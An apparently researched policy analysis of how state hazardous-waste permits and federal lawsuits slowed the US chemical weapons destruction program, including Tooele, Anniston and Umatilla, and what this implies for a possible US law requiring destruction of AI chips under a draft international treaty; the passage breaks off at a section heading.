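# Environmental permits and lawsuits as causes of delay in legally required weapons destruction, and what they imply for an AI chip destruction law

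## The 1985 destruction order, the laws it met, and the proposal to destroy AI chips

In November 1985 the United States Congress ordered the Department of Defense to destroy the country's chemical weapons stockpile by September 30, 1994. The order was section 1412 of Public Law 99-145, the defense authorization act for 1986. Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last munition, an M55 rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in July 2023, almost 29 years late. During the program, the Army had to obtain hazardous-waste permits from the states where the weapons were stored, and opponents of incineration sued over the plants at Tooele in Utah, Anniston in Alabama and Umatilla in Oregon. Accounts of the program often attribute the delay to those permits and lawsuits.

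The same problem could arise for computer chips. Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) would limit the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems, and a treaty of that kind could require its members to destroy some of those chips under supervision. No US law requires this. If Congress passed a chip destruction law, much of the environmental law that applied to the Army's program would apply to this work too, unless Congress provided otherwise.

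### The stockpile and its deadlines

The stockpile held roughly 31,500 tons of chemical agent: mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents GB (sarin) and VX. The Army kept it on Johnston Atoll, a US island in the Pacific, and at eight mainland sites: Tooele, Anniston, Umatilla, Blue Grass, Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Pueblo (Colorado), Newport (Indiana) and Aberdeen (Maryland). Tooele held the most. The federal district court in Utah, in *Chemical Weapons v. US Dept. of Army* (1996), put its share at 44 percent of the mainland stockpile, in more than 1.1 million separate containers. Some were rockets and mines that still held explosives, and others were plain steel tanks of agent.

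The M55 rockets caused particular concern. The stabilizer in their propellant breaks down slowly with age, which makes the propellant more sensitive to shock, and there was some indication that leaking agent could corrode a fuse and accidentally arm it. By 1996, the Army had identified roughly 1,000 of the about 30,000 M55s at Tooele as leaking. Judges later weighed the danger of keeping the weapons against the danger of burning them. However, *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (Hinton 1997), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reported an Army estimate that the stockpile would stay reasonably stable through 2013.

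The finishing date changed seven times. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (1994) and in the current version of the same section, the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions*, give this sequence:

| Deadline | Origin of the date |
|---|---|
| September 30, 1994 | Section 1412 as passed in November 1985 |
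| April 30, 1997 | Amendment of September 1988 |
| July 31, 1999 | Amendment of December 1991 |
| December 31, 2004 | Amendment of October 1992 |
| April 29, 2007 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from April 1997 |
| April 29, 2012 | Five-year extension under the Convention, granted in 2006 |
| December 31, 2017 | Outer limit in the January 2011 rewrite of section 1412 |
| December 31, 2023 | Outer limit after an amendment of November 2015 |

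Congress did not need to vote again to move the deadline from 2004 to 2007, because Section 1412 already provided that if the United States ratified a treaty banning chemical weapons, the treaty's date would replace the one in the statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993 and ratified in April 1997, gave its members ten years from its entry into force and allowed a single extension of up to five more. The United States asked for all five, but on April 10, 2006 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the country would miss the extended date as well. The 2011 rewrite kept the Convention's deadline but added an outer limit, and the program met the 2023 version of that limit with less than six months to spare.

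By the end of October 1992, Congress had postponed the deadline three times, by a total of ten years. The Army did not finish building its Tooele incinerator until July 1993, and the plaintiffs in the Utah case did not sue until May 1996. Their lawsuit therefore cannot explain those ten years of postponement, though it and other lawsuits may have affected the schedule later.

### What section 1412 required besides speed

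The same section that set the deadline required the Secretary of Defense to provide "maximum protection for the environment, the general public, and the personnel" doing the work. It also required "adequate and safe facilities designed solely for" destroying the weapons. The Army could use the plants for nothing else, and afterward it had to clean, dismantle and dispose of them under the applicable laws. (In 1999 Congress relaxed this last requirement by letting the Army and the state's governor agree on what to do with a plant.) These terms ruled out sending the agent to existing commercial incinerators. Each plant would be a new industrial facility that needed its own approvals.

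Section 1412 left the method of destruction open. It defined destruction as demolishing the weapons "by incineration or by any other means", or dismantling them so that they became militarily useless and harmless to people under normal circumstances. In 1988 the Army chose incineration at each storage site. Because the law also required maximum protection, anyone who thought another method was safer could argue that the Army was violating the same statute that set its deadline.

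The Utah plaintiffs did argue this, alleging violations of both the defense authorization act and the environmental statutes. The claim under the defense act was no longer before the court when it ruled in August 1996, but the plaintiffs made much the same argument under another law, with evidence that several newer technologies had safety advantages over burning.

Congress later added more conditions. In 1988 it required the Army to prove the technology at Johnston Atoll before testing equipment at the planned mainland plants. The Defense Department had scheduled that work to end by December 31, 1990, but the Secretary of Defense did not certify its completion until August 1993. The Army had anticipated some of this delay, stating in its February 1988 decision document that a full-scale trial at Johnston Atoll would mean postponing the 1994 date. In 1992 Congress created citizens' advisory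 commissions, each with nine members chosen by the governor, for states with small stockpiles and for any other stockpile state whose governor asked for one. It also told the Army to use an alternative to incineration at the small sites if the alternative was significantly safer, cost no more and could meet the deadline.

The original section does not appear to have contained a waiver, a provision that makes environmental requirements inapplicable to a project. It opened with "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", words that Congress often uses to override conflicting statutes, but it also required the Army to dispose of its plants under applicable law. From 1991 it let the Secretary pay states to help them process the permits for building and running the plants. The Army's conduct also suggests that there was no waiver, since the Army applied to Utah for a hazardous-waste permit in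 1986 and prepared environmental studies for the whole program and for Tooele.

The current text omits the phrase. It bars the Secretary from starting destruction at a site until the measures required by the site's waste and air permits are in place, "as approved by the appropriate State regulatory agencies". A general "notwithstanding" clause in a chip destruction statute may leave permit requirements in force, so if Congress wanted to remove them, it would do better to name the laws that impose them.

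### The environmental laws the program met

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. If the effects may be significant, the agency must publish a full environmental impact statement (EIS), and it must supplement the EIS if the project changes substantially or significant new information appears. An agency that has studied the harm properly may still go ahead, so plaintiffs in a NEPA lawsuit challenge the study. Courts generally uphold the agency's judgment unless it was arbitrary or capricious. The Army completed an EIS for the national program in 1988 and another for Tooele in 1989.

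The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976, the federal hazardous-waste law, requires a permit for most facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can authorize a state to run its own program in place of the federal one, and most states have this authorization. The permit specifies how a plant is built and run, so the operator must get the regulator to approve a permit modification before changing either. An incinerator must also pass a trial burn, a supervised test before full operation. At Tooele, the furnaces had to destroy 99.9999 percent of the test material.

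A state cannot normally regulate the federal government without Congress's consent. Congress gave that consent in RCRA, which requires federal agencies that run waste facilities to obey federal, state and local waste requirements, including permits, just as a private company must. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that this consent did not cover fines for past violations, and Congress amended the law later that year to cover them.

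Section 1412 gave the Secretary of Defense a deadline for destroying the chemical weapons, but the program needed permission to operate from state regulators, who were not bound by that deadline. Hinton told Congress that state requirements, although based on federal ones, differed from each other and occasionally changed. According to defense officials, some states changed their requirements for a health risk assessment well after work on it had begun.

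The same plants needed two more permits. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), EPA itself regulates the disposal of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), long-lasting toxic compounds once common in industrial products. The tubes used to ship and fire the M55 rockets contained PCBs, so the Tooele furnace that burned rockets needed approval from EPA as well as Utah. The TSCA rules allowed no more than one millionth of the PCBs to leave the stack. The Clean Air Act limits plants' emissions, largely through permits that states issue under federal standards, and Tooele also needed one from Utah.

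Private groups can enforce much of this law. RCRA, TSCA and the Clean Air Act each let private parties sue violators, including federal agencies, in federal court, usually after giving 60 days' notice. NEPA has no such citizen-suit provision, so its challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of federal agencies.

A lawsuit stops a project only if a court orders a halt. The order that matters most for a schedule is the preliminary injunction, which halts an activity while the case is undecided. The Utah court said the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win, that they faced an injury no later remedy could repair, that this injury outweighed the harm to the other side, and that a halt would not be against the public interest. The last two requirements are unusually important in a case about weapons destruction, because stopping the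 work leaves the weapons where they are. The plaintiffs asked the court to block trial burns with live agent for the year or so before trial, and it refused. A lawsuit can therefore run for years while delaying the program very little, so the number of suits is a poor measure of the delay they caused.

### The proposal to destroy AI chips

The most detailed text on destroying AI chips is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full articles with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, so the coalition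 would check compliance by tracking where the chips are and what they are used for.

Article V would require each country to gather its "covered chip clusters" in declared facilities. A covered chip cluster is a set of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country would have to locate its clusters, move them and file a register of them with an international technical body. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips afterwards would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

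Under the provision at the end of the article, a broken, surplus or retired chip would count as a working one until the technical body had arranged certification of its destruction. Countries could destroy chips only under oversight and by methods the technical body had approved, and they would have to record each destruction in a certificate submitted to that body. The article also bars the salvage or resale of components unless the technical body expressly authorizes it. Nobody has yet written the annex that is meant to set out the approved methods.

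Article V regulates destruction when it happens but, unlike section 1412, does not order any or set a date for finishing. The 120 days apply to consolidation, which Scher and colleagues treat in the commentary as the alternative to destruction. Current chips have few built-in security features, so in their view a government that did not gather its chips in monitored places would, for now, have to destroy them all. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring.

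The agreement could still lead to large-scale chip destruction. The commentary says that consolidation would make it easier to disable a country's chips if that country kept violating the terms. The version on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "destroy" where the paper uses "disable". Countries could also agree to reduce their chip stocks, or a government could decide that guarding retired chips indefinitely was more trouble than shredding them. In the United States, any of these might require a chip destruction statute, and its drafters would have to set a deadline, because Article V has none.

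They would also have to supply the environmental provisions, because Article V and its notes do not discuss waste permits, environmental review or air emissions from a destruction site. The commentary does consider some domestic law. It suggests that the US government could take chips by eminent domain and pay the owners. It also mentions the Clean Air Act, but only as a precedent for restricting private industry, since Congress amended that act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol. The omission is understandable in a draft meant for many countries, each with its own environmental law, but it would matter a good deal in a country that had to build or license the destruction plants.

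Two terms of the article would make permitting matter more. A chip would count as functional until someone certified its destruction, so if a plant stood idle for want of a permit, chips would accumulate in monitored storage and inspectors would have to keep guarding them. The salvage ban would interfere with ordinary electronics recycling, which pays for itself partly by recovering usable parts and metals, and material that nobody may reuse is more likely to count legally as waste. On the other hand, retired processors do not leak nerve agent, and nothing in the draft calls for an incinerator. The chemical weapons record shows that permitting can push work past a federal deadline, but the hazards that drew close attention to Tooele would be mostly absent from a chip shredding plant.

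A bill now before Congress also refers to destruction, though apparently not of chips. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Sanders and Casar's published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, one of the agency's tasks would be to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The summary does not mention destroying chips.

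The difference matters legally because an AI system is software whose core is a file of numerical parameters. An agency could supervise the erasure of that file without producing any waste for RCRA to regulate. If the agency decided that destroying a system meant destroying the machines it ran on, the waste laws would apply. The amount of work would then depend on how many systems met the bill's definition, which covers any AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The summary also commits the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and an agreement modeled on Article V would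 extend destruction to the chips.

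## How state hazardous-waste permits set the pace

The Army could not build an incinerator until the state had issued a RCRA permit, which then governed the plant until it closed. Each site had its own regulator. The National Research Council, which organizes scientific advice for the US government, reported in *Systems and Technologies for the Treatment of Non-Stockpile Chemical Warfare Materiel* (2002) that EPA had authorized all the stockpile states to run their own hazardous-waste programs, and that each state's rules listed the chemical agents differently.

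### From application to full operation

An operator first files an application that describes the wastes, the equipment and how the plant will run. Tooele's application filled 14 binders, according to Bobrick's *A Reasoned Response to NIMBY Opposition to Incineration of Chemical Weapon Stockpiles* (1993). (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard".) Bobrick was an Army lawyer and wrote as a critic of the local opponents. State staff review the application and ask for whatever is missing. They then publish a draft permit, the public has 45 days to comment, and the state holds a hearing if any concerned citizen requests one. If the state approves the plant, it issues a ten-year permit.

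Construction comes next. The General Accounting Office (GAO) described the Army's usual order of work in *Chemical Weapons* (2003). Once the plant was built, the contractor began a phase the Army called systemization, testing individual components, then whole systems, and then the full processing line with simulated munitions. Near the end of this phase, the contractor ran small burns with measured amounts of metal added to show that emissions would stay within limits.

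The National Research Council's *Review of Chemical Agent Secondary Waste Disposal and Regulatory Requirements* (2007) describes the formal trial burns that followed, using Umatilla's permit as typical. The operator first had up to 720 hours of running time to bring a furnace into working order, and the state could double that limit. The operator then ran a surrogate trial burn, feeding the furnace a substitute such as the solvent perchloroethylene, which is harder to destroy than nerve agent. This test required three runs under each of three conditions: low temperature, high temperature with metals added, and high temperature with the exhaust filters in use.

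A furnace that passed could go on to an agent trial burn, which used the real chemical. The plants generally repeated this test in each furnace for each agent. Operators ran it at the highest feed rate and in otherwise unfavorable conditions, assuming that a furnace that passed would also comply in normal use. Afterward, the furnace could operate at only half the tested rate until the state approved the preliminary data, which usually took about 30 days, and then at 75 percent. It could operate at the full rate only after the final report was approved, and that report could be 20,000 pages long. Some plants finished destroying an agent before that approval arrived. These terms were still more generous than those for commercial incinerators, which generally kept to their old limits until the regulator had accepted the results.

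RCRA sorts permit modifications into three classes. Class 1 covers routine changes, such as updated plans. Class 2 covers minor changes to the process or to the type and quantity of waste, and class 3 covers changes that substantially alter the plant. The operator must notify everyone on the plant's mailing list of all three, but only classes 2 and 3 require a public comment period and sometimes a meeting. The plan for each agent trial burn counted as a separate major modification. RCRA permits for other kinds of treatment involve the same steps, except for trial burns, which apply only to plants that burn waste.

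The prospect of having to modify a permit could be enough to affect the Army's plans. In *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1993), GAO recommended running the Johnston Atoll tests around the clock, because the Army intended to run the mainland plants that way. The Defense Department declined, saying that it would have to modify the plant's environmental permits and that this made the idea uneconomic.

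### What 99.9999 percent means

Regulators judge an incinerator mainly by its destruction and removal efficiency, the share of a chosen chemical that goes in and does not come out of the stack:

efficiency = 100 × (feed rate − emission rate) ÷ feed rate

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) requires the destruction or removal of 99.99 percent of most hazardous waste, and 99.9999 percent of especially dangerous kinds, such as waste containing dioxins. The permits for the chemical weapons plants applied the stricter standard to chemical agent.

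In early tests, according to Bobrick, the liquid incinerator at Johnston Atoll burned 750 pounds (about 340 kilograms) of sarin an hour. At that rate, a standard of 99.9999 percent efficiency would allow about a third of a gram an hour to leave the stack, compared with 34 grams at 99.99 percent. A furnace that released one gram an hour would destroy about 99.9997 percent of the sarin and fail the 99.9999 percent standard.

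The percentage covers only the chemical fed into the furnace. It does not count new compounds that form when burning is incomplete, and burning cannot destroy metals. The permits therefore set separate limits for dioxins, mercury, lead and several other pollutants, so a furnace could destroy agent extremely well and still exceed one of these limits.

### Tooele, 1986 to 1996

Utah's review of the Tooele application was fairly quick. The Army began the permit process in 1986 but, by Bobrick's account, did not file its final application until September 1988, seven months after formally choosing incineration. According to the U.S. District Court in Utah, the state published a draft in April 1989, held hearings and gave approval in June. The later dates in the table come from Bobrick, the court, the National Research Council's list of trial burns, and GAO, which dates the start of operations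 to August 1996.

| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 to September 1988 | About two years | The Army prepares its application and settles on incineration |
| September 1988 to June 1989 | 9 months | Utah reviews the application, publishes a draft and holds hearings |
| June to September 1989 | 3 months | The Army finishes the EIS for Tooele, Utah issues the air permit, and the Army awards the construction contract |
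| September 1989 to July 1993 | 46 months | Construction, with redesign along the way |
| July to August 1993 | 1 month | The plant stands complete while the Johnston Atoll tests await certification |
| August 1993 to June 1995 | 22 months | Equipment testing |
| June 1995 to August 1996 | 14 months | Surrogate trial burns in four furnaces, and approval to burn agent |

Construction and equipment testing took 68 months, more than half of the decade. The permit most clearly accounts for the nine months of state review and the 14 months that began with the first surrogate burn, just under two years in total. Some of that time would have passed even without a permit, because the Army would still have needed a test like the surrogate burns at Tooele, which served mainly to show that the furnaces were ready for agent.

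Congress's condition that the Johnston Atoll plant first be shown to work seems to have directly delayed Tooele by only about a month, because the certification came just after construction ended. The indirect effect was larger, because the Army was building Tooele while still discovering faults at Johnston Atoll, and it kept redesigning the new plant to correct them. For example, after agent escaped at Johnston Atoll on December 8, 1990, engineers changed the line and nozzle that fed agent into the liquid incinerator, and made the same change at Tooele. Utah approved numerous permit modifications in these years, many for corrections like this.

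Stephen Conver, an assistant secretary of the Army, told Congress in 1992 that schedule constraints had led the Army to begin the Utah plant before it had fixed the bugs in the first one. The statutory deadline therefore probably caused some of the redesign and some of the permit modifications that resulted from it.

The permit also affected the pace after August 1996. Utah had limited the plant to half capacity for the first six months with each type of agent, and the Army ran its sarin trial burns in the four furnaces between January and August 1997. The Defense Department lengthened the whole program's schedule in 2001, and the reasons GAO listed included lower destruction rates set by regulators, overly optimistic engineering estimates, and the time needed to refit a plant between agents.

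### Anniston: a late permit and a rejected test

The Army chose incineration at Anniston in July 1991. Its 1996 schedule assumed that Alabama would issue the permit by the end of September 1996, but the state issued it almost nine months later, on June 19, 1997. In March 1997, Hinton had told Congress that the schedule allowed a total of one month for delays in construction, testing and operation. The permit was then expected to be about eight months late, which would push the end of the work into the middle of 2005, past the legal deadline of December 31, 2004.

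A second permit problem came during testing, when state regulators rejected the results for one of the furnaces because a subcontractor had not followed the permit's test protocol. GAO blamed permitting for delay at Anniston, where the start of operations had slipped 12 months, from July 2002 to July 2003. But the plant finished systemization in January 2003 and then stood idle while the Army and local officials argued about emergency plans for schools and for residents who could not protect themselves. The rejected test could therefore have caused at most about half of the 12-month delay.

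Permit modifications continued for as long as the plant ran. *Hazardous Waste Facility Permit* (2007), a renewal issued by the Alabama Department of Environmental Management, had 19 numbered modifications by January 2014, about one every four months, though it also covered other waste operations at the depot.

### Umatilla: design changes and heavy metals

Oregon issued the Umatilla permit in 1997. The state commission had to consider Oregon's own statutory criteria as well as the federal rules, and it answered objections under both in its *Summary of Public Comments and Commission Responses* (1997). Opponents challenged the Umatilla and Anniston permits in court, but the problems at both plants during testing had other causes.

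Oregon's environmental agency, DEQ, expected to change the permit often. Its page *Umatilla Chemical Depot* calls the permit an "operating document" and lists alterations to the plant, new information and new regulations as reasons to modify it. The operator had little freedom to make changes before getting approval, because the permit's *Standard Permit Conditions* (2012) prohibited any treatment that needed a permit and did not have one. When the contractor had to reprogram software and change parts of the design, the Army needed permit modifications, and operations started later than planned.

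In October 2002, regulators temporarily shut the plant down because its furnaces emitted unexpectedly large amounts of heavy metals during surrogate testing. Testing could not resume until the contractor had fixed the problem. GAO reported in 2003 that the Army had postponed the start of operations from July to December 2003 because of a failed small-scale burn, apparently the same event. The first furnace did not begin its shakedown on sarin until October 2004.

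Oregon was not especially slow in handling trial burns. At Umatilla, an average of ten months passed between the Army's submission of a test plan and the start of the burn. The National Research Council compared this with a trade group's examples from commercial incinerators in the 1990s, where approval of the plan took 17 months on average and ranged from 5 to 50. The council concluded that the times were similar, though on these numbers the Army waited somewhat less than industry did.

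### Why requirements differed from state to state

The number of trial burns varied between plants for a technical reason. By January 2007, Tooele and Umatilla had each completed or scheduled 18, and Anniston and Pine Bluff 14 each. Umatilla's four additional burns were for a second liquid incinerator, which Anniston and Pine Bluff lacked. That furnace needed one surrogate burn and three agent burns.

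The Army could have asked to run fewer tests. RCRA lets an operator submit results from one incinerator instead of testing a similar one, and Dow Chemical had done this for sets of identical boilers. The chemical weapons plants used the provision only twice, both times at Tooele, where results from one liquid incinerator were used for its twin. The National Research Council found the early caution understandable because neither the operators nor the regulators had experience with such plants. By 2007 it wanted the Army to use the provision much more, and Oregon's regulators said they had been expecting the Army to ask.

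Health risk assessments, which estimate the harm that a plant's emissions could do to people nearby, differed more. Neither federal law nor the hazardous-waste regulations of Alabama, Arkansas, Oregon or Utah required them, but all four states demanded them under a general power in RCRA to add permit conditions. Nearly all commercial hazardous-waste incinerators also needed one, so the Army was not singled out. But besides the changes midway, Army officials complained that nobody had fully defined the assessments' scope at the start.

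An early draft of Utah's assessment for Tooele estimated the risk to a subsistence farmer and to a breastfeeding infant. The final version replaced the farmer with three cases based on a survey of farming in the area, and it dropped the infant. The plaintiffs in the 1996 lawsuit objected to leaving out the infant, because infants take in dioxins through breast milk, but the U.S. District Court in Utah accepted calculations by the Army's side that put the infant's exposure within EPA guidelines.

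States also required the Army to update these assessments after each round of agent trial burns. The National Research Council found only minor differences between the original estimates and the updates at all four mainland incinerators. The later updates may therefore have added little protection for the time they took, though regulators could not have known that until they had seen several of them.

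A state's staffing and its familiarity with a technology also affected how quickly it issued permits. Utah had approved the huge Tooele plant within nine months of the final application, but it was slower with a research permit for cryofracture, which freezes munitions so they break apart easily before burning. The Army had expected that permit in September 1990, but Utah said it lacked the resources to finish on time and issued it in May 1991. Utah later took more than five years to issue a permit for a mobile unit, even though the unit neutralized chemicals instead of burning them, and the first version of the permit covered only phosgene, a choking agent from the First World War. The National Research Council reported that the Army canceled the unit in March 2001 while it was still negotiating with Utah over other agents.

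### State laws aimed at the incinerators

Some legislatures added conditions of their own. GAO warned in *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1992) that states had passed or were considering laws that could delay the incinerators or prevent their construction. Bobrick described four cases as they stood in early 1993:

- Kentucky required an applicant to show that a comparable plant, already operating at similar scale, had achieved 99.9999 percent destruction under all conditions, including malfunctions and unplanned shutdowns. Monitoring data also had to show no emissions that posed any risk of acute or chronic health effects. Another Kentucky law barred a construction permit if the local governing body or a local court disapproved.
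- Indiana had similar rules on destruction and emissions, which applied to six named chemical agents.
- A Maryland bill that had passed one chamber would have required clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable alternative existed. Permits would have lasted no more than six months.
- Colorado's law on siting hazardous-waste incinerators exempted plants that destroyed chemical munitions under a treaty. Both chambers had voted to remove the exemption, and the bill was with the governor.

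Kentucky's rule on comparable plants was a severe obstacle because the Army had almost no record to offer. Only the Johnston Atoll plant was in full operation at the time, and it was still undergoing tests.

Bobrick thought that such laws were designed to keep permits from being issued. This is partly plausible, particularly for a permit that would expire every six months. But RCRA allows states to be stricter than the federal government, and Congress had itself demanded "maximum protection" for the public. Not all the conditions were extreme. At Newport, where the Army neutralized VX chemically, Indiana demanded a health and environmental risk assessment. The National Research Council called this reasonable because the state asked much the same of commercial plants that burned PCBs. Four rounds of air sampling at Newport detected none of the 48 chemicals of concern. The council did find,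 however, that Indiana's rules on transporting the leftover liquid were stricter than those industry had to follow.

The Army never built its standard incinerator in any of the four states. By 2003, GAO classified Newport, Aberdeen, Pueblo and Blue Grass as neutralization sites. The state laws were only one cause. Congress had also ordered studies of other methods and, in 1997, suspended planning for incinerators at Pueblo and Blue Grass.

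### The regulators' case and the Army's own part

Testing under the permits let regulators find at least one serious fault, the metal emissions at Umatilla, before any nerve agent entered the furnaces. The rejected test at Anniston is a weaker example, because the subcontractor's use of the wrong procedure did not mean that the furnace was defective. But regulators could not have told from those results whether it was. Many of the permit modifications in Utah were for safety improvements that the Army wanted to make and the state approved.

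The Army also planned badly for permits it knew it needed. Hinton testified in 1997 that it had consistently underestimated the time needed to get them, and that its latest schedule again allowed too little. Five years earlier, in *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1992), GAO had told Congress it could defer $9.1 million the Army had requested for equipment at one plant, because the environmental permits would probably come late. By 2003 the Army had still not approved a plan for managing such risks, although an official had drafted one in June 2000. A Defense Department official told GAO that the program's approach was crisis management.

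The Army sometimes began work before asking for public comment. It started burning munitions at Johnston Atoll under a temporary authorization and began preliminary construction at Anniston under a special one. This may have saved some months, but it gave opponents a fair complaint, because the process depends on public review. In 1993 GAO recommended that the Army submit its requests early enough for full review and comment. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, noting that the Defense Department had done what it could to stress the program's importance and that the states set the final priorities for permits.

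## Federal lawsuits against incineration

Opponents of incineration could contest permits before state regulators, and they also asked federal courts to stop the work at least seven times between 1990 and 2007. Judges refused every request. The clearest pause in the work was at Tooele in the summer of 1996, when the Army agreed to wait for a ruling, and it lasted at most seven weeks.

### The Tooele suit

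On May 10, 1996, nearly three years after the Army finished building the plant, three groups sued the Army, the Defense Department and EG&G Defense Materials, the contractor that ran the plant. The groups were the Sierra Club, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a Kentucky organization that campaigned for alternatives to incineration. Their complaint cited five federal statutes and Utah nuisance law. Judge Tena Campbell dismissed several claims early. The remaining claims were that the Army should have supplemented its environmental impact statements under NEPA, that the rocket furnace would break the TSCA rule on PCBs, and that the plant would be a nuisance.

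The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction on June 12. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Tooele Chemical Agent Facility Starts Disposals* (1996), Utah approved trial burns with chemical agent on June 26. The plaintiffs then sought a temporary restraining order, a short emergency halt, and the Army agreed not to burn agent until the judge ruled on the injunction. She heard nine days of evidence and refused the injunction on August 13. The plant began destroying sarin rockets on August 22.

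### The harm the plaintiffs had to prove

Of the four requirements for an injunction, irreparable injury mattered most. If the plaintiffs could show such an injury and that the balance of hardship tipped decidedly their way, they only had to raise serious questions about the merits, rather than prove that they would probably win. But the injury had to be "both certain and great". In most NEPA cases, plaintiffs can point to construction that will permanently alter a place. The Tooele plant was already built, so these plaintiffs had to rely on the health risks of running it.

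Nobody disputed that the furnaces would emit dioxins. The plaintiffs relied on a reference dose of one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day, which a federal health agency had published in 1989. The agency had taken the lowest dose that harmed animals and divided it by 1,000 as a precaution. Campbell reasoned that doses below this level might well be safe, but doses above it were not necessarily harmful. People in most industrialized areas already exceeded it. The plaintiffs' other main source was a 1994 EPA draft on dioxin. The draft was marked not to be cited or quoted, and EPA's own Science Advisory Board had questioned significant parts of it.

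She treated Utah's health risk assessment the same way. The state had made cautious assumptions, starting with the highest emissions measured at Johnston Atoll and scaling them up to Tooele's greater capacity. It assumed that the many compounds instruments had not detected were emitted at twice the detection limit, and that all the dioxin belonged to the 17 toxic types out of 210 possible ones. In Campbell's view, such an assessment sets a range of safe exposure and does not predict injury. Evidence that a breastfeeding infant might be exposed above the safe level therefore did not prove that any actual child would be harmed.

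This standard was very hard to meet. Regulators use safety margins because nobody can directly measure the harm from low doses, and a plaintiff who relies on the same science can rarely prove in advance that an injury is certain. The judge's ruling is easier to defend because it covered only the year or so before trial, which would add little to anyone's lifetime exposure.

The plaintiffs' evidence on accidents came largely from the plant on Johnston Atoll, which in six years had three confirmed releases of live agent to the air and one slight injury to a worker from agent. A safety manager from the Army Inspector General's office described many other faults, but Judge Campbell found that he had no personal knowledge of many of them. For example, he stated that deteriorating firebricks had caused an explosion, but an Army risk manager testified that no such explosion had happened. Campbell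 accepted that the Army might have underestimated the risks to some degree, but she found no evidence that anyone was likely to be injured before trial.

The NEPA claim involved a different kind of injury. Courts have held that going ahead without a proper study can itself be an irreparable injury, because a study that comes after the decision cannot inform it. Campbell accepted the principle but thought the injury small in this case, because the Army had decided to build the plant long before and what remained was "a daily decision to burn chemical agent which can always be stopped". If the plaintiffs won at trial, the Army could still write the supplement, and the trial burns would supply useful data for it. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because an agency that has already built and started a plant is probably less willing to reconsider it, whatever a later study finds.

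### Eleven days of storage

Campbell then assumed that the plaintiffs' risks were serious enough and weighed them against the danger of leaving the weapons in storage. The Army had compared these risks for the whole program in 1987 and updated the analysis for Tooele in 1995. Its analysts estimated how likely accidents were, including earthquakes and aircraft crashes, and how many people they would kill. They concluded that 6.2 years of operation, then the plant's expected life, carried the same risk of fatalities as eleven days of storage. For the people living closest, storage was 100 times as risky as disposal.

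On these figures, a year of storage carried about 33 times the fatality risk of the plant's entire operation. The plaintiffs wanted to stop the plant for roughly a year, so the comparison badly hurt their case.

The Army revised the numbers within months. The final analysis appeared in *Chemical Weapons Working Gp. v. US Dept. of Army* (1997), in which Judge Campbell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah ruled on a second injunction request. The last column of the table divides the days of operation by the days of storage that carry the same risk.

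| Version of the analysis | Expected operation | Storage with equal risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, before the court in August 1996 | 6.2 years | 11 days | About 206 |
| Final, before the court in March 1997 | 7.1 years | 34 days | About 76 |
| Final, leaving out rare events such as earthquakes and aircraft crashes | 7.1 years | 2.3 days | About 1,130 |

The draft had exaggerated the danger of storage in two ways. It assumed that all the agent spilled inside a storage igloo, the bunker that held the weapons, would run outside and evaporate. It also assumed that if one igloo of M55 rockets exploded in an earthquake, all the others would explode too. The final version corrected both assumptions, used the actual processing schedule, and moved the most dangerous weapons to the front of it. Leaving out rare events strengthened the Army's case in the comparison because earthquakes accounted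 for a larger share of the plant's risk than of the storage risk.

The analysis counted sudden accidents but left out the effects of breathing or eating small amounts of pollution over many years, which were a large part of what the plaintiffs feared. Campbell acknowledged this but said that such exposure mattered only for the time needed to reach a final decision. The omission probably did not change the answer about a one-year halt, because even on the final figures, pollution over the plant's whole life would have had to carry nearly ten times the fatality risk of all its accidents to equal the risk of a single year of storage.

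The comparison between burning and waiting was less useful for deciding how to destroy the weapons. The plaintiffs wanted a different method, which would also have ended the storage risk, but later, so the real dispute was about how much longer the weapons would stay in storage. In *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Dept. of the Army* (1997), the Tenth Circuit described the choice as one between burning the weapons immediately and storing them until alternatives were feasible. It cited a 1994 report by the National Research Council's committee on the stockpile, which had concluded that the added storage risk would more than cancel any safety gained from a new technology.

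The Army could make this argument only because nerve agent is dangerous to store, so a government that wanted to destroy computer chips could not make the same argument.

### Deference to the Army's experts

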